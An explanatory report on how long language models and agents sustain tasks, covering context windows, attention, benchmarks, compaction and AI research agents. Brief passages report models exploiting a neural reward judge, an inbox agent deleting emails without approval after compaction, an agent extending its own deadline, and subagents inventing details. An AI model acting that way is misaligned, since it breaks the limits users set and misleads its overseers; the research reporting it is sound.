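# How long language models can sustain a task, and how far they can generate and check scientific hypotheses on their own

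## Background: context, agents and the stages of research

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time, using what it learned from a very large body of writing about which continuations are likely. The first products built on these models answered one question at a time. Developers now also connect models to other software and leave them to work on a single job for hours, and some of these systems attempt scientific research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that attempt the whole research process, from picking a problem to writing the paper. How long a system can sustain a job is separate from whether anyone can tell that the result is right, and a system may do well on only one of the two.

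### Tokens and the context window

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token is usually a short word or part of a longer one, though it can be a single character or punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English that a token is about four characters, so 100 tokens make about 75 words. The count for a given text varies by language and by model, because models split words differently.

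A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Anthropic's developer guide to the Claude models, *Context windows*, compares it to working memory, as distinct from what a model has learned in training. The article or error message a model is working on has to fit in the window, along with the model's answer. Leading models of 2026 have windows of about a million tokens, or some 750,000 English words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released in September 2026, has a window of one million tokens and the same 128,000-token limit on output.

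The window matters for long work because a language model by itself keeps no record of earlier requests. In a conversation, the surrounding software resends the earlier exchanges with every new message, so the input grows each turn. If the input reaches the limit, the model stops writing. Accuracy may suffer well before that point, as Anthropic warns its users that it declines as the number of tokens grows.

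### Written-out reasoning

Models do better on many hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A system that answered at once proposed a sugar cube. A system that reasoned first considered a pencil and a candle, found that some of the clues fitted them badly, and settled on a coffee bean. Developers charge for reasoning tokens as output, though users often do not see them, and the tokens take up room in the context window while the model works.

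The gain is largest on work with many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task with steps so easy that only their number could make it hard. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99, then named words from the list and asked for the running total of their numbers. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could not complete even four steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-R1, the version that reasons first, completed more than 100, and GPT-5, the best model in the comparison, completed more than 2,100.

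The same study contains a short piece of arithmetic that explains why modest improvements in a model can greatly extend what it finishes. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes *t* steps without error with probability *p*^*t*, and the number of steps at which its chance of success has fallen to *s* is

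H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

If *s* is one half, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step reaches 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time reaches 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer, but would hardly show up on a test made of short questions. Real models can do better or worse than the formula predicts. They can notice and correct an error, which the formula assumes they can't. But when Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, models that answered without reasoning went on to make more mistakes, while models that reasoned first did not.

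### Agents

An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that assembles the model's input, calls other programs for it and keeps the loop running without human direction. This code is more often called a scaffold.

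Suppose the job is to repair a faulty program. The scaffold sends the model a description of the job and a list of the tools it may use, such as a command line and a file editor. The model can only produce text, so it writes a request to run the program's tests, and the scaffold runs them and adds the output, such as an error message, to the context window. The model then writes a change to one of the files, which the scaffold applies, and another request to run the tests. This continues until the model writes that the job is finished or the allowance of time or tokens runs out.

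### Training on checkable answers

Much of the ability to keep working comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and undergoes adjustments that make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For long tasks the score usually comes from a verifier, which is whatever decides that an output is right. Here the verifier is a program that compares an answer with the known one or runs the model's code against tests. In the formulation that appears in *Explorer-Zero* (2026), an attempt is a sequence of actions and observations, the verifier gives the whole sequence a 1 or a 0, and training maximises the average. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied the method to a model without first showing it examples of human reasoning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the training compared each attempt's reward *r* with those of its group:

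A = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If four of the 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns 1, each right attempt gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and training shifts the model towards the right ones. Although the reward did not depend on length, the written reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, with more checking and more fresh starts. Over the same training, the score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

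Longer reasoning appears to be a by-product of rewarding correct answers, and rewarding length directly works less well. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), researchers gave a small model extra reward for longer responses. The responses became much longer, but accuracy barely changed. This result comes from a single model and may not hold for larger ones.

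Developers train agents in much the same way. The model in *T1* (2026) learned from tasks on a Linux command line, with a score based on how many of each task's automatic checks passed. This kind of training takes a lot of computation when tasks are long, because the reward arrives only after a long series of tool calls, as Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before the Rollout Ends*. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the mean in the formula above, and the model learns nothing from hours of computation. To address this, Yao and colleagues predict from the early part of a run how it will end. In their training experiments, this did 1.9 percentage points better than a method that waited for complete runs, and it used about half the tokens.

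All of this depends on a verifier that the model cannot fool. DeepSeek-AI did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such a judge during large-scale training. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing what its designers wanted. The method works well for mathematics with known answers and code with tests, but a new scientific claim usually has neither a known answer nor a ready test.

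### Three meanings of "long"

Claims about long-running AI can refer to the length of the input, of the run or of the task.

Input length is the number of tokens the model processes at once, which the context window limits. Run length is how long the agent works, measured in hours or tokens. In the tests reported in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, each model had up to 24 hours to speed up programs for graphics chips. Anthropic has described its model Claude Fable 5 as staying focused "across millions of tokens", more than its context window holds.

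An agent can process millions of tokens during a task without coming near the limit of its context window. In *FrontierSmith* (2026), a coding agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 113 turns and 6.3 million tokens per task on open-ended programming problems. That total probably includes the history that the scaffold sends again at each turn. If each of 100 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the window holds only 100,000 tokens at the end, but the model has processed 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or just over five million.

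A task's length is the time a human expert would need for it, however long the AI takes. The research organisation METR uses this measure for its time horizon, the task length at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), describes the time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace.

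METR counts a thousand separate mathematics problems, each of which would take an expert an hour, as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent that worked through them in order would run for a long time, but no problem depends on any other, so a thousand agents could divide them up. Finding one sentence in ten million words is similar. The text comes to roughly 13 million tokens, far more than the context windows described above, but separate copies of a model can search different parts at the same time.

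Debugging a system in which each fix exposes the next fault cannot be split up this way, because what to try on the fifth fault depends on what the first four repairs changed and which attempts failed. Whoever takes over the job needs that history. If an expert would need 16 hours for the job, it counts as a 16-hour task, even if an agent finishes in two hours and never fills a tenth of its context window. A larger window gives an agent more room for its records but does not ensure that it will draw the right conclusion from them.

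### The stages of research

Research, like debugging, tends to be long because the choice of each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones. To see its stages, suppose biologists know that yeast makes a certain enzyme but not which gene carries the instructions for it. They choose a problem when they take up that question rather than another, and form a hypothesis when they name one gene as the likely source. To design a test, they work out what should happen if they are right: yeast without the gene should grow poorly, and should recover when they add the substance that the enzyme normally produces. A person or a robot then runs the test by growing the cultures. Interpreting the outcome takes judgement, because slow growth might come from the missing enzyme or from a contaminated dish. Finally, the biologists decide whether to accept the result, perhaps after repeating the experiment,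 and whether to build on it.

Machines were used in this cycle well before language models were. Ding and colleagues describe how the "Robot Scientist" programme joined hypothesis, experiment and interpretation into a closed loop in yeast genomics two decades ago. Its systems logged each hypothesis in a form that others could audit. Mathematics follows a similar cycle, with a proof in place of the experiment. A proof checker, a program that examines every step of a proof written in a formal language, can determine whether the proof is correct.

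Generating a hypothesis means proposing a claim specific enough that some observation or argument could count against it. Verifying a hypothesis means obtaining a proof, or evidence other than the proposer's confidence, that is strong enough to decide whether the claim is right.

Descriptions of AI scientists, systems built to carry out several or all stages of research, do not always include verification as a separate stage. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides the work into six stages: literature review, idea generation, experimental preparation, experimental execution, scientific writing and paper generation. The survey's diagram places reflection and evaluation in a frame around the whole process, but none of the six stages is the decision to accept the result. A system could complete them all and produce a paper whose main claim is false. Ding and colleagues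 list some of the ways this happens: a comparison against a weak rival method, a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or a result picked out afterwards from many attempts. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a design closer to the yeast example, a cycle from hypothesis to test to evidence to belief, which makes what the agent accepts an explicit part of its work.

Systems also differ in how many of these decisions they make without a person. Ding and colleagues count a system as an autonomous research agent if it chooses its own next action within at least one stage. Both a program that only proposes ideas and one that goes from an idea to a finished manuscript can qualify. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone who chose the problem or who decided that the answer was right.

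## How well models reason over long inputs

An agent working on the fifth bug in a program needs the history of the first four, which is often in its context window. How much this history helps depends on how well the model uses earlier text. Nearly all current language models do this through attention, which is also why long inputs take a lot of computation.

### How attention works

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which changes them. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. The model computes three more lists from each token's list: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes the kind of information that would be useful at that token's place in the text, the key describes the kind of information the token can supply, and the value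 is the information itself.

Take the sentence "Mara froze the sample after labelling it". When the model processes "it", one round of attention goes as follows:

1. The model multiplies the query for "it" by the key of each token so far, number by number, and adds up the products. The better a key matches the query, the higher the score.
2. It converts the scores into weights, which are all positive and add up to one.
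3. It multiplies each token's value by that token's weight and adds the results to the list for "it".

If "sample" receives a large weight, the list for "it" now carries information about the sample, and the next layer can build on it. In symbols, let *s*ⱼ be the score of token *j*, which is the sum from step 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries in the query. At position *i*, the weight of token *j* is

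*w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ᵢ)).

Each layer does this many times in parallel, in separate "heads" that pick up different relations between tokens.

### What length costs

Each attention head compares the token at position *i* with *i* keys, including the token's own. An input of *n* tokens therefore requires *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons per head in each layer. That is about 500,000 for a thousand tokens and about 500 billion for a million, so a text a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many comparisons.

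Memory grows more slowly. Every later token needs the keys and values of the earlier ones, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, and each key or value contains 128 numbers of 2 bytes. One token then takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A million tokens take up about 328 GB, roughly ten times the memory of a well-equipped laptop, for a single conversation. Doubling the text doubles the memory and quadruples the comparisons. Some designs save work by comparing each token with only a selection of the earlier ones, at the risk of leaving out one that matters.

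### Effective context and how to test it

A model's effective context is the longest input on which it can do a given task reliably. It depends on the task and on the success rate that counts as reliable, so one model can have several effective contexts.

The easiest task is to find one fact. In the 2023 Needle in a Haystack test, the tester places a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. The question usually repeats words from the sentence, so the model can find it by matching words. A harder version removes this overlap. In one example, the model must name the character who has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

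Finding one of several similar facts is even harder. MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) tests this with a long conversation in which the user makes nearly the same request several times. The model might have to find the third of eight poems on the same subject. All eight match the description, so the model has to keep track of their order.

Other tasks require the model to combine facts in several steps. The input to Graphwalks is a long list of one-way links between points with meaningless names. In one version, the model must find a point's "parents", the points that link directly to it. In another, the model must do a breadth-first search, starting at one point and finding every point it links to, then every point those link to, and so on. If the model misses a point early on, it can also miss the points that are reached through it.

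The effective context of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026 with a window of about a million tokens, depends heavily on the success rate required. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) collects the model's scores on the eight-needle version of MRCR. They stay above 90% up to 64,000 tokens, then fall to 79.3% between 128,000 and 256,000 and to 36.6% between 512,000 and a million. GPT-5.4's effective context on this task was therefore about 64,000 tokens by a 90% standard and about 256,000 by a 75% standard.

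### The "Context Rot" experiments

A model may score lower on a longer input only because the longer problem is harder. A bigger Graphwalks input, for example, usually contains a bigger network to search. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty by keeping the question fixed and changing only the amount of surrounding text. Chroma develops retrieval software, which selects relevant passages for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models do worse on long inputs, but it published its code for others to check.

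The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and members of the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. For the needle tests, they used essays and scientific papers as haystacks, with eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. They also varied how closely the needle resembled the question in meaning. Most models handled loosely related needles in short inputs. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the resemblance was weak. The difficulty of the questions could not explain the drop, because the same models had answered the same questions with less text around the needle.

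In another experiment, the researchers added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the correct answer was to write every week. One distractor attributed different advice to a college professor, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. Claude models more often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

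In the test closest to ordinary use, the researchers asked each model 306 questions about old chat histories. They asked each question once with the full history, which averaged 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history did not contain the dates. Reasoning before answering improved results on both versions but did not close the gap.

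Unexpectedly, all 18 models found needles more easily when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order than when they left the essays intact. Chroma offers no firm explanation for this, or for the decline in general.

### What has improved since

The models in Chroma's tests are now several generations old. Later ones do far better at finding similar facts, as OpenAI's own scores on eight-needle MRCR show:

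| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 100.0% | 96.3% |

Anthropic's models improved sharply too. At a million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% a few months later, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*. Small differences between companies' scores mean little, because test settings vary. The survey lists three scores for GPT-5.2 at around 256,000 tokens, from 63.9% to 77.0%, depending on who ran the test and how they averaged the results. OpenAI reports Astra's best score across all levels of reasoning effort, so a user on a lower setting may get worse results. Still, a rise from 36.6% to 96.3% in six months is far too large to be due to such differences.

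MRCR contains many near-duplicates, so Astra's score is good evidence that the best models no longer mix up similar passages as they did in 2025. MRCR's questions describe the target in much the same words as the original request, so the score is weaker evidence about questions that share few words with the answer. Chroma saw performance decline fastest on those questions.

Scores on multi-step tasks have also risen, though not as far. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40% on the breadth-first search task in Graphwalks at a million tokens. Claude Mythos 5 scored 79.4 out of 100 at that length and 91.1 at 256,000 tokens, according to figures that Agentpedia takes from Anthropic's system card, a technical report that accompanies a model. The score, called F1, penalises both missing points and wrong ones. On the parents task, where every link in the answer is one step away, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at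 a million tokens. The inputs are the same length for both tasks, so the 18-point gap comes from what the model has to do with the links it finds.

The long-context section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 contains only ProgramBench, a test closer to real work. An agent receives a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read, and its documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests across 166 programs, in runs that ranged up to the full million-token window. The score is an average over all these runs, so readers can't tell from it whether the model did as well in the longest runs as in the shortest.

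### Fixing bugs in one attempt

An agent can get good results without reasoning well over long inputs, because it can split a job into short steps and carry results between them in notes or summaries. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, each with tests that a correct fix must pass.

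Raju and colleagues first ran models as agents that could open files and run commands. On samples of about 100 faults, GPT-5-nano repaired 31%, DeepSeek-R1-0528 30.3% and Qwen3-32B 15.2%. The full record of a run usually stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, a small part of the context window. Failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones. The extra text may have confused the models, but harder faults may also take longer to work on. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

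The models then received about 64,000 tokens of code at once and had to give the repair in a single reply. The input always included every file that needed changing, so the models did not have to search for them. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B repaired 7% of the faults, and GPT-5-nano repaired none. Some replies gave wrong line numbers, and others tried to edit files that did not exist.

Raju and colleagues conclude that agents succeed by breaking work into short steps, and that models cannot yet debug reliably from long inputs. The token counts support the first conclusion for these models and tasks. The second is less secure because models in the single-reply test not only had longer inputs but also could not run the tests, read an error message or correct a badly formatted edit, as an agent can. Without a test of single replies to short inputs, it is unclear how much of GPT-5-nano's drop from 31%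 to zero came from length.

Both models in the long-input test were also small, and only GPT-5-nano was tested in both halves of the study. The results are a poor guide to how well the leading models of late 2026 reason over long inputs, since some of those models fill a million-token window during a single ProgramBench task.

### Why accuracy declines

Distractors are the best-supported cause, because Chroma compared inputs with none, one and four of them, and accuracy fell as the number rose. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes the same problem in real code. SymPy, a mathematics library, ignored some coordinates when measuring the distance between points of different dimensions, and related code elsewhere in the input distracted the model from this fault. Shortening the input does not always help, though, because for other faults in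 the study the extra code was necessary to understand the repair.

The arithmetic of attention suggests how irrelevant text could do harm even when none of it resembles the answer. The weights add up to one, so each added token takes a share. Suppose one relevant token has a score *g* points above all the others, which tie. Its weight among *n* tokens is

exp(*g*) / (exp(*g*) + *n* − 1).

If the relevant token's attention score leads the others by 6.9 points, it gets half the weight among a thousand tokens but only 0.1% among a million. To keep half among a million, it would need a lead of 13.8 points. Real models have many heads and layers and can learn to produce large leads, so this is a difficulty that training has to overcome rather than a fixed limit. The calculation also doesn't explain Chroma's finding that distractors did more damage in longer inputs, because a distractor that scores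 as high as the right answer gets the same weight as the answer at any length.

Evidence is mixed on whether a fact's position in the input affects how reliably models use it. Tests in 2023 found that models used facts at the beginning or end more reliably than facts in the middle. Chroma placed the fact to be retrieved at eleven different positions and found no notable difference between them. But when it asked models to copy a long run of one repeated word containing a single different word, they placed the different word most accurately when it came near the start. This test also required long outputs, so the errors could have come from writing the copy rather than reading the input.

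Models may also reason poorly over long inputs because they see few long examples in training. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026) notes that models first learn from fairly short texts and that a larger window does not guarantee good use of it, but it cites earlier work for these claims and does not test them. The rapid gains at a million tokens fit this explanation because the window did not grow, but a change in the design of the models could also have produced them. To settle the question, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models with different amounts of long text and compare them.

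### From a million-token window to reasoning over a million tokens

The size of the window is the figure that developers advertise, and it is tempting to conclude that a model with a million-token window can reason over a million tokens. Written out, the argument is:

1. The model accepts a million tokens at once.
2. Attention gives it access to all of them.
3. A model can use whatever it has access to, at any length and for any task.
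4. Therefore the model can reason over a million tokens.

Models can accept a million tokens without using them well, even though ordinary attention connects each token to every earlier one. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a million tokens in 2025 but scored 16.4% on eight-needle MRCR at about that length. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a window of the same size, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6 Astra does too, but it scored 96.3%, so window size could not have predicted the difference between its score and Gemini's.

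A model that can find any fact in a million tokens can't necessarily reason with all of them. It can find every fact it needs and still draw the wrong conclusion. Small error rates also add up over many lookups. If each lookup succeeds 96.3% of the time, a chain of ten comes out right about 69% of the time and a chain of twenty about 47%, unless the model catches its mistakes.

The conclusion may still hold for a particular model on a particular task, and it now nearly holds for finding one of several similar passages. Testing it on work such as debugging or reviewing a scientific literature would require giving a leading model the same problem several times, with all the necessary material present each time and the surrounding text growing from ten thousand tokens to a million.

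## Keeping a long task going beyond the context window

An agent that works for days can produce more text than even a million-token window holds, and its accuracy may fall well before the window is full. The scaffold has to control what stays in the window, what moves to storage and what is deleted.

### What a run of several days needs

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Salesforce that spent ten days reproducing a published result about reinforcement learning, with a person checking in once a day. The original finding was that training collapses when a model learns from attempts by a much older version of itself, and that a particular correction prevents this. The agent confirmed both parts in about 40 experiments. Over the ten days, the scaffold reset the context of the model in charge 47 times.

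The work continued through these resets because the agent kept a record in files: the current state, the person's earlier decisions, the plan, the open questions and a card for each experiment. The model read these files at every restart. If its session crashed, a separate program started a new one from the files. The agent also recorded lessons from failures. When a worker model stopped watching a training job too early and left a machine idle, a warning went into every worker's instructions. When the same failure happened again, a new check in the scaffold prevented workers from stopping while they had a job running.

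The agent used 2,215 of its budgeted 3,000 GPU hours. Cheaper models did most of the hands-on work, and a job moved to a more expensive model only after failing review twice. Each experiment had a card, written in advance, with the criteria for success and for stopping early. This was one run with no comparison, so we can't tell which of these parts were necessary. The agent still referred 25 questions to the person.

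A rule for abandoning a whole line of research is harder to write. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent work for ten weeks on the design of an image-recognition model. The agent logged every change it tried, kept the change if accuracy rose and reversed it otherwise. Nine of the first 13 changes helped, but only six of the next 29 did, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. The agent still carried on in the same way until people gave it access to the research literature and let it change more of the code. Much later it wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different design, then proposed another small variation. It had a complete record of its failures, but its instructions rewarded small, safe steps and contained no rule for giving up on an approach.

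### Summarising and clearing the context

The usual way to free space is compaction. When the text reaches a set length, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, its coding agent Claude Code also keeps the five files it opened most recently. A milder method, clearing, replaces old tool results with a short placeholder. The context still shows that the agent opened a file, and the agent can reopen it if it needs the contents.

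*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that waiting to compact until the window is nearly full leaves outdated and mistaken text in it for many steps, while compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt a half-finished piece of work.

A summary is a guess about what the agent will need later (*Wait...what was I doing?*, 2026), and the agent can't tell from the summary alone what is missing. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how compaction affects performance by making models summarize their context at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The tasks included replicating machine-learning papers and rebuilding programs in ProgramBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored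 about 0.60 on paper replication at the higher thresholds and 0.38 at the lowest.

Compaction hurt retention of the task's rules more than it hurt scores. ProgramBench forbids agents to copy the original program, go online, or submit work derived from the original. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agent could reread its code on disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real users' sessions, instructions about how to work or what to leave alone disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

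In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent tidying an inbox had to get approval before deleting anything. It complied until its context was compacted into a summary, then deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had left out the rule in 28 of those 30. Restating the rule right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so most of the harm came from losing the rule, though some agents broke it even when it was in their context. A scaffold can reduce the risk with little overhead by restoring the original instructions word for word after every compaction.

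Other lapses are easier to overlook. After compaction, the agent in three of the five research runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) mistook a message it had already answered for a new one, then extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds.

### Notes in files

An agent can also write notes as it works and read them after a reset. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested how much such notes help. They left 13 agents using Claude Opus 4.7 in a simulated island world for 30 hours, with no assigned task. The scaffold cleared each agent's context every hour but kept its files. Afterwards, the researchers gave these agents specific goals and compared them with agents whose notes were blank. When the goal was to get objects onto a high peak, the experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects there, compared with 3.5 for the agents with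 blank notes.

Both groups used the same model, so the difference had to come from the files. To confirm this, the researchers went through one agent's notes and erased every mention of throwing a rock hard enough to create new blocks. The agent then built an average of two towers, down from six, while its scores on the other goals did not change.

Notes also preserve mistakes. One agent recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent built taller towers once the researchers deleted the note. A note can also be true when the agent writes it and become false later. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent found that blending pairs of training images hurt accuracy on a small dataset, so it left blending off for a larger one, where blending turned out to help. It rechecked its old settings only after a person told it to. Recording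 the conditions under which each finding held would make such errors easier to catch.

### Retrieval

With retrieval, the agent keeps only a pointer to information, such as a file name or a search query, and loads the text when it needs it. This saves space in the context window but takes time, and it works only if the agent looks for the right information. The agent can also retrieve its own history. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores every event of a run in a log outside the context window. The model can reread the events that led up to an action, and after a crash a new copy of the scaffold can resume from the last entry.

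An agent may not recover lost details even when it has a complete log. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where the file was. This did no better than an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on paper replication fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One likely reason is that an agent has no cue to search for a rule it has forgotten.

### Subagents

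An agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, another run of a model with its own empty context. The subagent might read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, which leaves more room in the main agent's context window. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, subagents improved Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs.

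Information can be lost in the main agent's instructions to a subagent or in the subagent's report, and the agent receiving the message can't see what was left out. Two subagents may therefore do the same work or make incompatible assumptions. The method works better for independent searches than for fixing a series of bugs in which each repair exposes the next.

### Recursive language models

Compaction works badly when any detail of a long input might matter. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep the input out of the main model's window and let the model query it with code:

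1. The scaffold stores the input as a variable in a running Python session. It tells the model how long the input is and shows it a short extract.
2. The model writes code to search the input or cut it into pieces.
3. The code can call a language model on each piece, in a loop if necessary, and store the answers in new variables.
4. The main model sees only a shortened version of whatever the code prints, and decides what to run next.
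5. When it has an answer, it stores it in a variable that the scaffold returns to the user.

The method is recursive because a model in step 3 can itself work in this way, with its own code and further calls. The number of levels is the depth. The table shows scores out of 100 with GPT-5 as the main model:

| Method | Questions over 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | Labelling and counting entries (131,000 tokens) | Comparing pairs of entries (32,000 tokens) |
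|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On questions over many documents, an ordinary coding agent did as well as the recursive method once the input was in a file. Recursion made a large difference on questions about pairs of entries. The input for those questions fitted easily into GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, but a thousand entries form almost 500,000 pairs. Code can go through every pair after the model has labelled each entry. The scores for compaction are probably too low, because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries.

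Each call receives only its own piece, so a connection between two pieces is lost unless the code brings them together. A poor first division of the problem often leads to a poor answer. Qwen3-Coder, which is weaker at writing this kind of code, made many syntax errors, and its score on the labelling task fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. The median run cost less than asking GPT-5 directly, but the average was higher because of a few runs in which the model had difficulty finding an answer.

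### LOCA-bench

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) compares several of these methods on the same office tasks. For example, an agent might have to collect exam dates from emails and a course website and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the amount of material grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, measured as the tool output when a script reads everything relevant. Each of the 15 tasks has five versions at each of seven sizes, which makes 525 test cases. A program checks the final state of the files and accounts and gives no credit for partly correct work.

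| Model | Context window | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Gemini's context window could hold four times the largest set of material, so lack of space does not explain Gemini's decline. Agents often stopped looking too soon. One agent, asked to find products in a shop's catalogue, stopped after finding no match in the first 100 of more than 200. In a different kind of error, another agent read a machine's vibration level correctly as 1.61 but later wrote 2.46.

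However, as in Graphwalks, a longer input usually means more work. A student with more courses has more exams to enter, and one wrong entry fails the whole task, so not all of the decline is due to length.

With 128,000 tokens of material, the choice of method made a clear difference:

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Clearing tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
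| Compaction | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Notes in files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Calling tools from code | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

With 75 tasks at this size, a difference of 2.7 points is only two tasks. Compaction also started only at 200,000 tokens for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, whose runs averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens without it, so it probably never began in many of them. Calling tools from code helped all three models. For instance, the model writes a short program that goes through every page of the catalogue and returns only the matches. Most of the material never enters the context window, as with recursive language models.

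Subagents hurt performance in this test. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 34.0% to 26.7% in Anthropic's agent scaffold, which encouraged it to use subagents. It launched subagents without the tools they needed, had to do the work itself, and in some cases made up details. The models tested date from late 2025, and newer ones may delegate better.

### How errors add up

If errors are independent and go uncorrected, an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes a 100-step job with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, and the agent then redoes the step correctly, the chance that an error survives falls to 0.1% per step and the job succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. With the same checks, a 1,000-step job succeeds about 37% of the time.

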